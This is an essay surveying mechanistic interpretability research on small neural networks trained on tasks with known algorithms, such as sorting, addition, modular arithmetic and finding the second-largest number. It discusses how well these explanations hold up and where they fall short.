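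In this case, a researcher could tell from the known algorithm what to look for. The next item in a sorted list is always the smallest number above the current one, and an attention pattern shows whether a head attends to that number. This is easier than recognising a cosine, but the evidence is weaker, because a head can attend to the right number without the output depending on it. The hackathon's three judges gave the project 4.3 for mechanistic interpretability and 2.7 for generality, which seems about right.

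The account may not apply far beyond networks with one head. Bagiński and Kolly found that extra heads led to more complicated algorithms. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, later found two main arrangements in one-layer networks with several heads. In one, each head handles its own part of the range of numbers. In the other, which they call copy-suppression, some heads specialise in lowering scores. Row 3.1 only asked about sorting fixed-length lists, so the original answer still counts, but transformers can sort in more than one way.

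### Multi-digit addition

Quirke and Barez relied more heavily on the known algorithm in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023). Before looking for circuits in their one-layer network, they listed the sub-tasks that any correct method of addition must include: adding two digits while ignoring carries, detecting when a column produces a carry, and detecting when a column sums to exactly 9, because such a column passes on a carry from its right.

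The school method of addition starts with the units, but the network writes its answer from left to right and has to produce the largest digits first, so the school method does not describe how the network adds. According to Quirke and Barez, the network uses three heads to get the thousands digit. One adds the two thousands digits, another determines whether the hundreds column carries, sums to 9, or does neither, and the third determines whether the tens column carries. These results have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and the neurons map each one to a digit.

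This method uses only the two columns to the right of each digit, so it should fail on certain sums. For 45 + 55, the tens sum to 9 and the units produce a carry, so the network can correctly put a 1 in the hundreds place. For 445 + 555, the hundreds and the tens both sum to 9, and the carry starts in the units, three columns from the thousands digit, so the method gives 0 where the correct digit is 1. Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis and then found that the network had high loss on such sums.

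That prediction is better evidence than a description of how the network gets ordinary sums right, because far fewer methods would fail on exactly the same rare sums than would agree on ordinary ones. It was possible only because the rare cases can be identified in advance from the rules of addition. A random sample of questions would contain very few long chains of carries, so Quirke and Barez generated extra questions that had them.

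They tested the heads by replacing each head's output with its average value. For questions without carries, disabling the head that adds digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the other two raised it only to 0.08. They didn't show experimentally that the neurons combine the results as described, or work out how the network handles the leading digits. They also didn't study subtraction, which row 3.8 mentions.

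*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024, since revised) fills some of these gaps by covering 46 networks trained on addition, subtraction or both, most of them with two or three layers. Adding a second layer had fixed the problem with long carries, which adding heads to a one-layer network had not. Twenty-nine of the networks exceeded 99.99% accuracy, and the accurate ones shared the same basic circuit, though the head that did a given job varied between networks. The detailed causal tests, including activation patching, cover only four of the networks, and the paper makes no claim about large language models, which add in other ways.

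One of its checks shows how exact answers help researchers catch their own mistakes. The researchers disabled parts of the network one at a time to map which ones mattered, then ran it with only the mapped parts switched on. It still chose correctly between addition and subtraction, but it got particular digits of the subtraction answers wrong. The map had missed about ten attention heads that could substitute for one another, so disabling any single one had made almost no difference. Restoring them brought subtraction back to at least 94%, while restoring the same number of randomly chosen parts barely helped. Because every digit has a known correct value, the researchers could see which part of the answer was wrong and investigate it.

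### Tree search

The problem in row 3.12 of the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* is to train networks on automata and check whether the results match the theory. The row links to *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), which is about a somewhat different task. The network receives a goal and the connections of a branching tree, and has to output the path from the root to the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that the network starts at the goal and traces the path backwards, about one step per layer.

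The tree has only one correct path, so every step of a proposed explanation has a definite right answer. The network has six layers, too many to count as small under the definition used here. This makes it a rare case where the algorithm is known and a deeper network has been explained in fair detail.

It only loosely answers row 3.12, though. The strict count of seven algorithmic entries includes it. Excluding it would leave six and raise the probability that none of them falls on a toy language model by chance from 0.018 to about 0.034.

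### Several modular tasks

Row 3.11 is about training a single network on several tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) extends the modular addition set-up to subtraction, multiplication and polynomials such as a² + b², using one-layer networks with p = 97. Some mixtures of tasks caused the network to grok all of them together, and sooner than usual, while others interfered with learning.

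To find out which tasks share an algorithm, researchers froze parts of a network trained on one operation and trained the remaining parts on another. Embeddings from addition helped with subtraction and vice versa, while embeddings from multiplication hindered both. This fits the idea that networks represent numbers in the same way for addition and subtraction.

The results for the middle of the network, between the embedding and the output, are harder to interpret. Freezing the middle of an addition network made subtraction difficult to learn, but so did freezing the middle of a subtraction network. The failed transfer from addition is therefore not good evidence that the two operations use different algorithms.

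The revised work on ordinary addition and subtraction answers row 3.11 more directly. In one network trained on both operations, 48 parts came from an earlier network that could only add. After training, 42 of them contributed to addition, 40 to subtraction with a positive answer and 29 to subtraction with a negative answer, so most were evidently used for more than one of these tasks. Networks that learned both operations from scratch also used some of the same parts for both.

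Networks trained on addition use a few frequencies, but Furuta and colleagues' multiplication networks seemed to use all of them about equally, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. More than two years later, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argued that the multiplication networks looked messy because they had been analyzed with the wrong kind of Fourier transform.

The argument rests on an old trick for turning multiplication into addition. With p = 5, every number from 1 to 4 is the remainder when some power of 2 is divided by 5: 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4, and 2³ = 8, which leaves 3. Multiplying 3 by 4 then means adding their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. Exponents wrap round at 4, so 5 becomes 1 and the answer is 2¹ = 2, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. When the numbers are ordered by their exponents, the multiplication network also has a few clear frequencies,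 and it can use the same sort of rotation as the addition network.

The networks were tiny and the researchers already knew how to multiply, but they lacked the right way to arrange the inputs. The exact answers couldn't expose this problem because Furuta and colleagues' measurements were correct. Multiplication does spread over all the frequencies when the inputs are in their ordinary order. Checking against known outputs can rule out an explanation that predicts the wrong answer, but it won't necessarily reveal that a true description has missed a much simpler one.

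## Does knowing the task's algorithm tell you what the model does?

In the cases so far, researchers knew the task's algorithm before they studied the network. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set two challenges that removed this advantage. He wrote two labelling rules, trained a small network on each, and released the networks but kept the rules secret. To win, solvers had to recover the rule and explain how the network worked. Casper explained in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that much of the field's progress had come from models and tasks that researchers chose themselves, and that he wanted problems that solvers couldn't choose to suit their methods.

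Casper wrote the rules for both networks' tasks, so he had task ground truth. He didn't have mechanism ground truth, because he supplied only the labels and training determined how each network computed them. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges within a few months, after roughly 24 working hours on each, and the two solutions differed greatly.

### A network that learned its rule

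The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper had chosen one image, a handwritten 1, and measured every other image's distance from it by adding up the differences between their pixels. Images very close to it or very far from it got the label 1, and those in between got 0.

According to Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, 48 of the 200 neurons in the network's second-to-last layer respond to images that resemble the chosen one, 31 respond to images that resemble its negative, and the other 121 do nothing. If either active group responds strongly enough, the network outputs 1. They tested this with causal scrubbing, swapping each neuron's activation for its activation on another image that should have the same effect. Between 93% and 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

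They described the rule in terms of similarity, not distance, but the two are almost equivalent. If x is an image, c is the chosen image and every pixel of c is either 0 or 1, then

Σ x(c − ½) = ½(Σ c − Σ |x − c|)

The left side is their similarity score, and the last sum is Casper's distance. Σ c is constant, so a higher score always means a smaller distance. The match isn't perfect for real digits, which have some grey pixels at the edges. Casper called the solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability.

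He also regretted publishing the chosen image as a hint. One person used it to find the rule by playing with the model, without any mechanistic interpretability. So someone can recover a hidden rule without understanding the mechanism, even when the network did learn the rule.

### A network that didn't

The second network was a one-layer transformer that received two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and output 0 or 1. Casper's rule keeps a running score z, which starts at 0:

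1. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to z.
4. If y < 133 − x and z is now below −3, add 5.5.
5. The label is 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

When x is 30 and y is 20, the first condition fails because 900 is more than 894. The second condition subtracts 2, and the third subtracts 1 because 164 leaves a remainder of 4, so the score is −3 and the label is 0. If y is 21 instead, the first condition holds, the score is 0 and the label changes to 1.

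Casper trained the transformer on half of the 12,769 pairs, and it labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found nothing in it resembling squares, roots or remainders. When they fixed the attention heads to their average behaviour, about 93% of the outputs stayed the same, so they concluded that attention did very little. The network seemed to look up a pair of stored values for x and another for y, add the two pairs to get two totals, and output 1 only if both totals passed a threshold. When they tested this explanation with causal scrubbing, accuracy was 94%, compared with 98.6% originally.

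On this account, the network had memorised the shapes of the regions labelled 0 and 1 and filled in the gaps. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore argued that the weights didn't contain Casper's rule, so no one could feasibly recover it from them. The challenge required the rule, but Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" because he thought the explanation was thorough enough to deserve the win.

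This led Casper to think that cherry-picked successes had encouraged the idea that neural networks are "doing program induction", meaning that training finds a compact program for the task. If networks mostly interpolate between examples instead, then in his view researchers shouldn't expect to find many mechanisms as neat as the one for modular addition. They also couldn't count on learning new science by interpreting a network, because even a perfect account of its mechanism might not contain the rule behind the data.

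One network is weak evidence for such a general claim, though Casper also cited theoretical work and the difficulty of interpreting larger models. Still, his task was unusually easy to interpolate. For any fixed x, the label switches at most twice as y goes from 0 to 112, so a network that has seen half of the pairs can guess most of the rest from their neighbours. In modular addition, by contrast, the correct answer changes every time either number goes up by one, and a one-layer transformer learned a compact method for that task from an even smaller share of the pairs.

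*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, a second account of the same transformer, also disputes the claim that it has no coherent algorithm. According to this account, the network learns a pattern for each value of x, such as "0 and then 1", along with rough positions for the switches. It builds these patterns from neurons with simple effects, such as pushing the right-hand part of a row towards 1. Four of the 1,024 neurons, which the author picked deliberately, reproduce 98.7% of the network's outputs on their own. Attention also matters more than the first solution suggested. Letting two of the eight heads behave normally and fixing only the other six to their averages raises the share of unchanged outputs from 92.9% to 98.9%.

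The author wasn't sure that this account was right either. As a check, the author set the weights of another transformer by hand so that it used a similar method, and it followed Casper's rule perfectly. This shows that the method can work, but not that the trained network uses it. The post also points out that if the second account is right and the first is wrong, causal scrubbing approved a wrong explanation. I think the two accounts may be partly compatible, since a network could store a pattern for each row and still interpolate to place the switches. But knowing Casper's rule in full didn't help anyone decide between the two accounts.

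### The Clock and the Pizza

There is a similar dispute about modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had explained their network as adding rotations, but Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks often use another method. They compared two one-layer transformers that add numbers modulo 59. Model A has constant attention, which can't depend on the input, and Model B has ordinary attention.

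A 12-hour clock shows the difference. On it, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock method adds the angles to get 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The Pizza method takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point lies on a line through the centre of the clock at 15°, half the angle of the answer. The midpoints for 11 and 2, and for 6 and 7, lie on the same line because those pairs also add up to 1 on the clock. The network therefore only has to determine which line the midpoint is on to get the answer.

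The weakness of this method is that some midpoints are close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is exactly at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The scores for a possible answer c therefore differ between the two methods:

Clock: cos(w_k(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, makes the score depend on how far apart a and b are, and researchers can test for this dependence. They can also nudge each input's embedding slightly and compare the effects on the score. The effects should be identical under the Pizza method, which averages the two embeddings first, but should usually differ under the Clock method, which multiplies them.

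| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two inputs' effects (1 means identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance (near 0 if the score depends mainly on how far apart a and b are) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles in the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in Model A's embedding and found that the Pizza formula then explained over 99% of the variation in the model's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. They concluded that Model A uses the Pizza method and Model B uses the Clock method.

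Two and a half years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the same two trained networks and came to the opposite conclusion. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and plotted the input to each group as a whole. A Clock should produce points on the rim of a circle, and a Pizza should fill the disc. Both networks produced the disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. The neurons in both networks were also most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza.

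A theorem supports this result. It assumes that each first-layer neuron receives one wave that depends on a plus another that depends on b, and that training treats the two inputs alike. If the waves are always shifted by the same amount, the points form a disc. If the shifts are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock's circle is impossible under these assumptions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the assumptions hold in practice, and concluded that the Clock doesn't arise naturally.

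*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also describes both models in the same way, as using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, the remainders after dividing by 3 and 5 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 14. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only the correct answer scores well at every frequency. For example, one group of neurons in Model A has frequency 15 and responds to numbers about 4 apart, because 59/15 is about 3.93.

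The older measurements are still valid despite the newer ones. The two networks' scores respond differently to the distance between a and b, even if the inputs to their first-layer neurons have the same shape. Part of the disagreement is about how different two networks have to be to count as using different algorithms, and knowing the correct sums doesn't resolve that. The original account of modular addition is still a very good description of the output scores of the networks it covered, but its explanation of how the first layer combines the two numbers is now in doubt.

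### Group composition

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The ways to shuffle five cards form another group, because one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. There are only 120 such shuffles, so a computer can easily list every correct answer.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, proposed one algorithm for all such groups and gave four lines of evidence for it. In this algorithm, a network with one hidden layer represents two elements as matrices (grids of numbers), multiplies them and converts the product back into an element. The rotations in modular addition would be a special case. Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on shuffles and gave a different explanation, in which the network divides the group into smaller, regular sets.

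*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), by Wu and colleagues, argues that both accounts left much of the networks' internal structure unexplained, and combines them into a fuller one. It also tests its explanation more strictly, by turning it into a mathematical proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The proof takes less computation than trying every input. Gaps in the explanation usually weaken the guarantee, because the proof has to assume the worst case for anything left out.

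They got good guarantees for a large fraction of their networks. Many of the networks where they failed turned out not to fit the explanation, so the failures were informative too. Proofs like these are better evidence than measurements that agree with a theory, because the earlier accounts were supported by such measurements and were still incomplete. But the proofs are much easier to write when the task has an exact rule and the network is tiny.

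### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation can pass even a strict test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

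A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in more than one way. It could compute "a or b, but not both", or it could compute "a without b, or b without a". These produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so the two explanations can't both be correct for a single mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly by themselves, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. Next, they started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that might implement each one. They counted a match as perfect only if changing the network's internal values always had the effect predicted from the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

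The ambiguity was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four didn't reduce it further.

The result is limited because XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), whereas an explanation of modular addition has to hold for 12,769. The circuit test is also fairly lenient because it runs each circuit with the rest of the network removed. This shows that the circuit *could* perform the task, but not that the full network relies on it. The second search is harder to dismiss because it intervenes on the whole network. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who believes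 the problem disappears at scale should demonstrate it.

They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network might accept any explanation that makes this possible. For people who want to know what the network is really doing, they suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

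Later work on larger models gives some support to a more relaxed view. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to switch between two rules, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

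This suggests that different circuits can be versions of one mechanism. It doesn't address whether a single circuit has several incompatible interpretations, so it doesn't refute the XOR result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a conflicting result. It varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, instead of the words in the input, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

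### Networks with a built-in answer

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing the mechanism first. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a program into a transformer's weights. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose commands correspond to operations that transformers can perform. Because the program specifies what the network computes, researchers don't have to infer it.

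The objection is that such networks look nothing like trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that they have no superposition. A method might do well on them for these reasons and then fail on a normally trained network.

InterpBench attempts a compromise. It contains 86 small transformers. 85 follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of the program to a part of a new network. During training, they swapped values between inputs in both the program and the network, and penalised the network whenever the results differed.

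This isn't quite enough, because parts with no assigned step can still affect the output. A network that should compute 3x + 2 might do some of the calculation in a spare part and still pass. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for any change in the output caused by swapping the values of unassigned parts. They trained each of the 16 main models until it passed both kinds of test every time on held-out inputs, which usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

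The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary networks, and a standard circuit-finding tool behaves more similarly on them too. But the networks' gradients (which show how a small change would affect the output) are unusually small, possibly because of the long training, and this may put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Each network also does only one thing, so the collection provides little evidence about methods for separating thousands of features.

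A more basic concern is that InterpBench may not provide mechanism ground truth at all. Its first training test is essentially the one that both XOR algorithms passed in the same network. The second penalty rules out many alternatives, but it can't show exactly what happens inside each attention head. When Gupta and colleagues set unassigned parts to zero, the outputs of some networks changed. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, although researchers widely regard zeroing as an unreliable test. InterpBench's networks are more realistic than Tracr's, but their mechanisms are less certain.

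### Extracting a program from a trained network

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) reverses Tracr's procedure. It starts with an ordinary trained transformer and tries to recover a program from it, without specifying the algorithm in advance.

The first step rewrites the whole network as a program in a variant of RASP. The translation is exact if the component that rescales activations between layers can be replaced by a simpler linear operation, but the program is far too long to read. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a text, a one-layer network became 56 lines and a four-layer network became 16,201,616. The second step removes every line that makes little difference to the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations like "select the previous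 position". Both networks ended up as equivalent three-line programs.

Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. They trained each network on inputs shorter than 50 tokens, then checked whether it still worked on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens.

| Type of task | Worked on longer inputs | Program extracted | Failed on longer inputs | Program extracted |
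|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages (strings with exact rules, such as balanced brackets) | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Sorting was one of the successes. The program uses the method that Bagiński and Kolly had described for row 3.1, but this time an automated procedure that didn't depend on anyone recognising an attention pattern produced it.

All of these tasks have exact rules, so a known algorithm can't explain why only some of the networks yielded a program. Performance on longer inputs was a much better predictor. This fits Casper's second challenge, which had a rule that the network apparently hadn't learned. It also suggests running a quick test on inputs unlike the training data before looking for an algorithm in a network.

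The check isn't perfect, since five of the 14 languages on which networks generalised yielded no program. One cause is the rescaling component, which failed on the network for brackets nested up to three deep but not on those for depths of two, four and twelve. Huang and colleagues regard the failures on networks that don't generalise as a finding about those networks, not a fault in the method. They may be right, but an extraction could fail either because the network has no short program or because the method missed it.

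Even when extraction succeeds, it doesn't always give the same program for the same task. Different networks trained to copy text in which every pair of neighbouring tokens is unique yielded two different programs, and changing how strongly the method favours short programs can also change the program it extracts. The method has so far worked only on small transformers with an older way of encoding positions, each trained on one synthetic task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

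## Is a small model enough?

Huang and colleagues' method has recovered programs only from small transformers, and most of the other networks that researchers have explained in detail are small too. But small size doesn't seem to be the main reason they could be explained, because some very small networks are still not fully understood. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a task with an exact rule. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

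### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For 4, 9, 7 the answer is the third position. The networks read the numbers one at a time and keep a few hidden values, one per neuron, which they update with the same weights at every step:

new hidden values = ReLU(W₁ × old hidden values + W₂ × next number)

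ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves other values unchanged. After the network reads the last number, a third set of weights converts the hidden values into a score for each position, and the highest-scoring position is the network's answer. A network with d neurons that reads n numbers has d² + d + dn parameters, so one with 16 neurons that reads ten numbers has 432.

| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's explanation | Best version built by hand |
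|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Full | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Probably full | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial | 99%, with 22 neurons |

In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. ARC's hand-built network finds it by subtraction. After the second step, one neuron holds the second number minus the first, the other holds the reverse difference, and ReLU sets whichever is negative to zero. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first step and 2 and 0 after the second. The scores are 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network picks the first position, where the 3 is.

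The trained network does much the same thing with weights that don't quite match. ARC divided all possible input pairs into six regions. Within each region, the difference between the two scores is a weighted difference of the inputs. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the right answer depends on two weights being equal, and training made them equal only to within about 1 part in 2,048. This mismatch produces wrong answers for about 1 in 13,000 pairs (1 in 2π × 2,048), which is very close to the measured error rate.

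### Predicting accuracy from the weights

ARC judges an explanation by how well it predicts the network's accuracy, and the prediction has to follow from the weights. Estimating the accuracy by running the network on random lists therefore doesn't count as an explanation. But an explanation should come as close to the true accuracy as this sampling does with the same amount of computation.

One run of the 432-parameter network takes roughly 2,900 multiplications, so a thousand runs take about 3 million. They estimate the network's accuracy, which is 95.3%, with a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. To match sampling, an explanation has to estimate that accuracy equally closely with the same number of multiplications. A single prediction could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights to make many slightly different networks and averaging the squared error over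 them.

ARC also has a stricter test for full understanding, called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, every surprising fact the researcher had to check and any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy. Checking whether a weight is positive, for example, counts as one bit. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. The explanation of the 10-parameter network came to about 40 bits, 22 of them from the two near-equalities. Making those weights so nearly equal plausibly took that many bits of optimisation, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling the network fully understood.

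Checking regions one by one was already inadequate for the 32-parameter network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region separately. The resulting estimate roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, but is less sure.

### The 432-parameter network

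The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers. The researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable function, as in ordinary mechanistic interpretability, and identified five. One tracks the largest number seen before the latest one, and a second tracks how much the latest number raised that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with a maximum, and two of them leave one earlier number out of that maximum.

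Leaving a number out is useful because it changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. In 4, 9, 7, leaving out 4 or 7 still gives 9, but leaving out 9 gives 7, the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten of these maxima and gets 99% of answers right, but it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections that ARC couldn't work out, and the small errors in ARC's description grow as it covers more complicated neurons. ARC never got an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy from its partial understanding. It would consider an estimate that matched sampling a major research breakthrough.

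ARC made this a public challenge, and two people took it up in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *AlgZoo*. The first studied four neurons and found a formula that explains 99.2% of the variation in their activations overall and about 95% for some subsets. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The commenter called this far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards, because it left out most of the other neurons and didn't show how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

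The second commenter, Keane, studied the whole network. When he set every input except the two largest to zero, the network got every answer right, so its mistakes seem to come from interference by the eight smaller inputs. Any explanation that covers only the two largest would predict 100% accuracy, which is a good reason to test explanations against the network's actual accuracy.

Keane then found that the hidden values follow a spiral over time and that their angle encodes a position, with a smaller correction that depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Someone asked whether he could turn this into an accuracy estimate, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied that he was getting close. He had worked out which neurons stay active after each large number, which reduces the rest of the calculation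 to ordinary linear algebra. But he wasn't sure he had followed the brief, and the thread contains no accuracy estimate.

The 432-parameter network has all three properties. A program for the task is easy to write, the network is tiny, and two people could apply ARC's test independently and agree on the result. Nobody appears to have met the challenge by October 2026, although it had been public for only about eight months.

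### A method that prefers large networks

ARC has since had more success with far larger networks, but only untrained ones with random weights. The main example in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) has four hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 328,000 weights, roughly 760 times as many as the network in the challenge.

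One group of methods starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, correlations and finer statistics of each layer's activations in turn, without running any inputs through the network. The best of these methods beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. For networks of fixed depth, with certain activation functions and small enough target errors, the time they need provably grows as n/ε², where n is the width and ε the target error. Sampling takes n²/ε², so the advantage increases with width.

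Having few neurons is a disadvantage for this method, apparently because random effects average out when a layer has many. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the number of neurons per layer, and K is how many orders of statistics they track. With K = 3, the formula gives about 0.000004 for four layers of 256 neurons, and 0.24 for the network in the challenge, which applies 16 neurons ten times. The conjecture doesn't cover trained networks or ones that reuse their weights at every step, so this comparison is only suggestive.

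Training is the other obstacle, because it gives the weights structure that random weights lack. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer, one of the researchers on the random-network project, discussed how to identify this structure and use it to improve the estimates. He wrote that ARC didn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He thought that finding good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be a huge red flag.

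Such small networks count as unsolved partly because ARC's standard is unusual. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a human, as long as an algorithm can use it. Most interpretability researchers want a partial account that people can follow. By the standard that closed row 3.1, on sorting, ARC's description of five neurons and Keane's spiral might already count as an answer. One could also reasonably argue that ARC's test requires something other than understanding, since nobody has to understand the result.

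A more lenient test doesn't make every small problem easy, though. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested an automated method on recurrent networks, the same general type as ARC's, trained on 62 algorithmic tasks. The method first tries to convert each network into a finite state machine, which moves between a limited number of distinct states, and then into a Python program. It produced a correct program for only 32 of the tasks, although all 62 had exact rules that a network could learn.

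### Handwritten digits

A small network can also lack a known algorithm. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) includes a note on networks that recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. The networks had one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons each, or about 13,000 to 59,000 weights in total. Anthropic's interpretability team chose them because it expected they would be easier than language models.

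Without a hidden layer, such a network is fairly easy to explain, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. With even one hidden layer, the neurons look inscrutable. The team suspected superposition and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. Many of the features looked interpretable. They resembled templates of digits, and one digit often had several, each matching a slightly different way of drawing it. A feature for 0 also raised the network's score for 0, which was the best evidence that the features were real.

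But the features could also have been just groups of similar images. The team had hoped to find a point beyond which extra features stopped improving the reconstruction much, since that might have indicated how many the network really had. They found no such point. To reconstruct the activations accurately, the autoencoder needed either many features active at once or about as many features as there were images, which would make the dictionary closer to a copy of the data than an explanation of it.

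The team found the problem harder than expected and moved on to language models. It later found interpretable features in an eight-layer transformer and in models with billions of parameters, but still had no clear evidence at any size that it had found the true features or all of them. The researchers also said small models might be "just pathological in some way" and not form crisp abstractions.

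The network in Casper's first challenge also classified handwritten digits. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained a layer of it that was larger than any in Anthropic's networks, while researchers did not manage to explain Anthropic's smaller layers. However, Casper's labels came from a short formula, and nobody has such a formula for whether an image shows a 7. This isn't a controlled experiment, because the two projects used different tests and Casper had given a hint.

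### Names and pronouns in GPT-2 Small

The best-known example of progress on a larger network is indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang and colleagues, explains how GPT-2 Small does this using 28 of its 144 attention heads, which fall into seven groups. OpenAI trained the model on ordinary text and didn't design it for this task.

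The heads follow the rule fairly closely. Some detect that "John" is a repeat. Others use this to steer a later group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Researchers can generate as many suitable sentences as they like by swapping names and places, and they know the right answer to each. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses 40,000 such sentences.

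The explanation has limits. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually find circuits with a narrowly defined prompt format, although language models can do the same task in many formats. A circuit found that way could be one of several the model uses. Rows 2.18 to 2.28 of the 2022 list mostly cover other gaps, such as the role of the neurons between attention layers and why some heads take over when a researcher disables the name movers. The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* lists completed work for only the first two of these 11 rows. Row 2.18 is about whether the same circuit appears in a set of models from Stanford, and Nanda noted that people could copy the existing code almost exactly.

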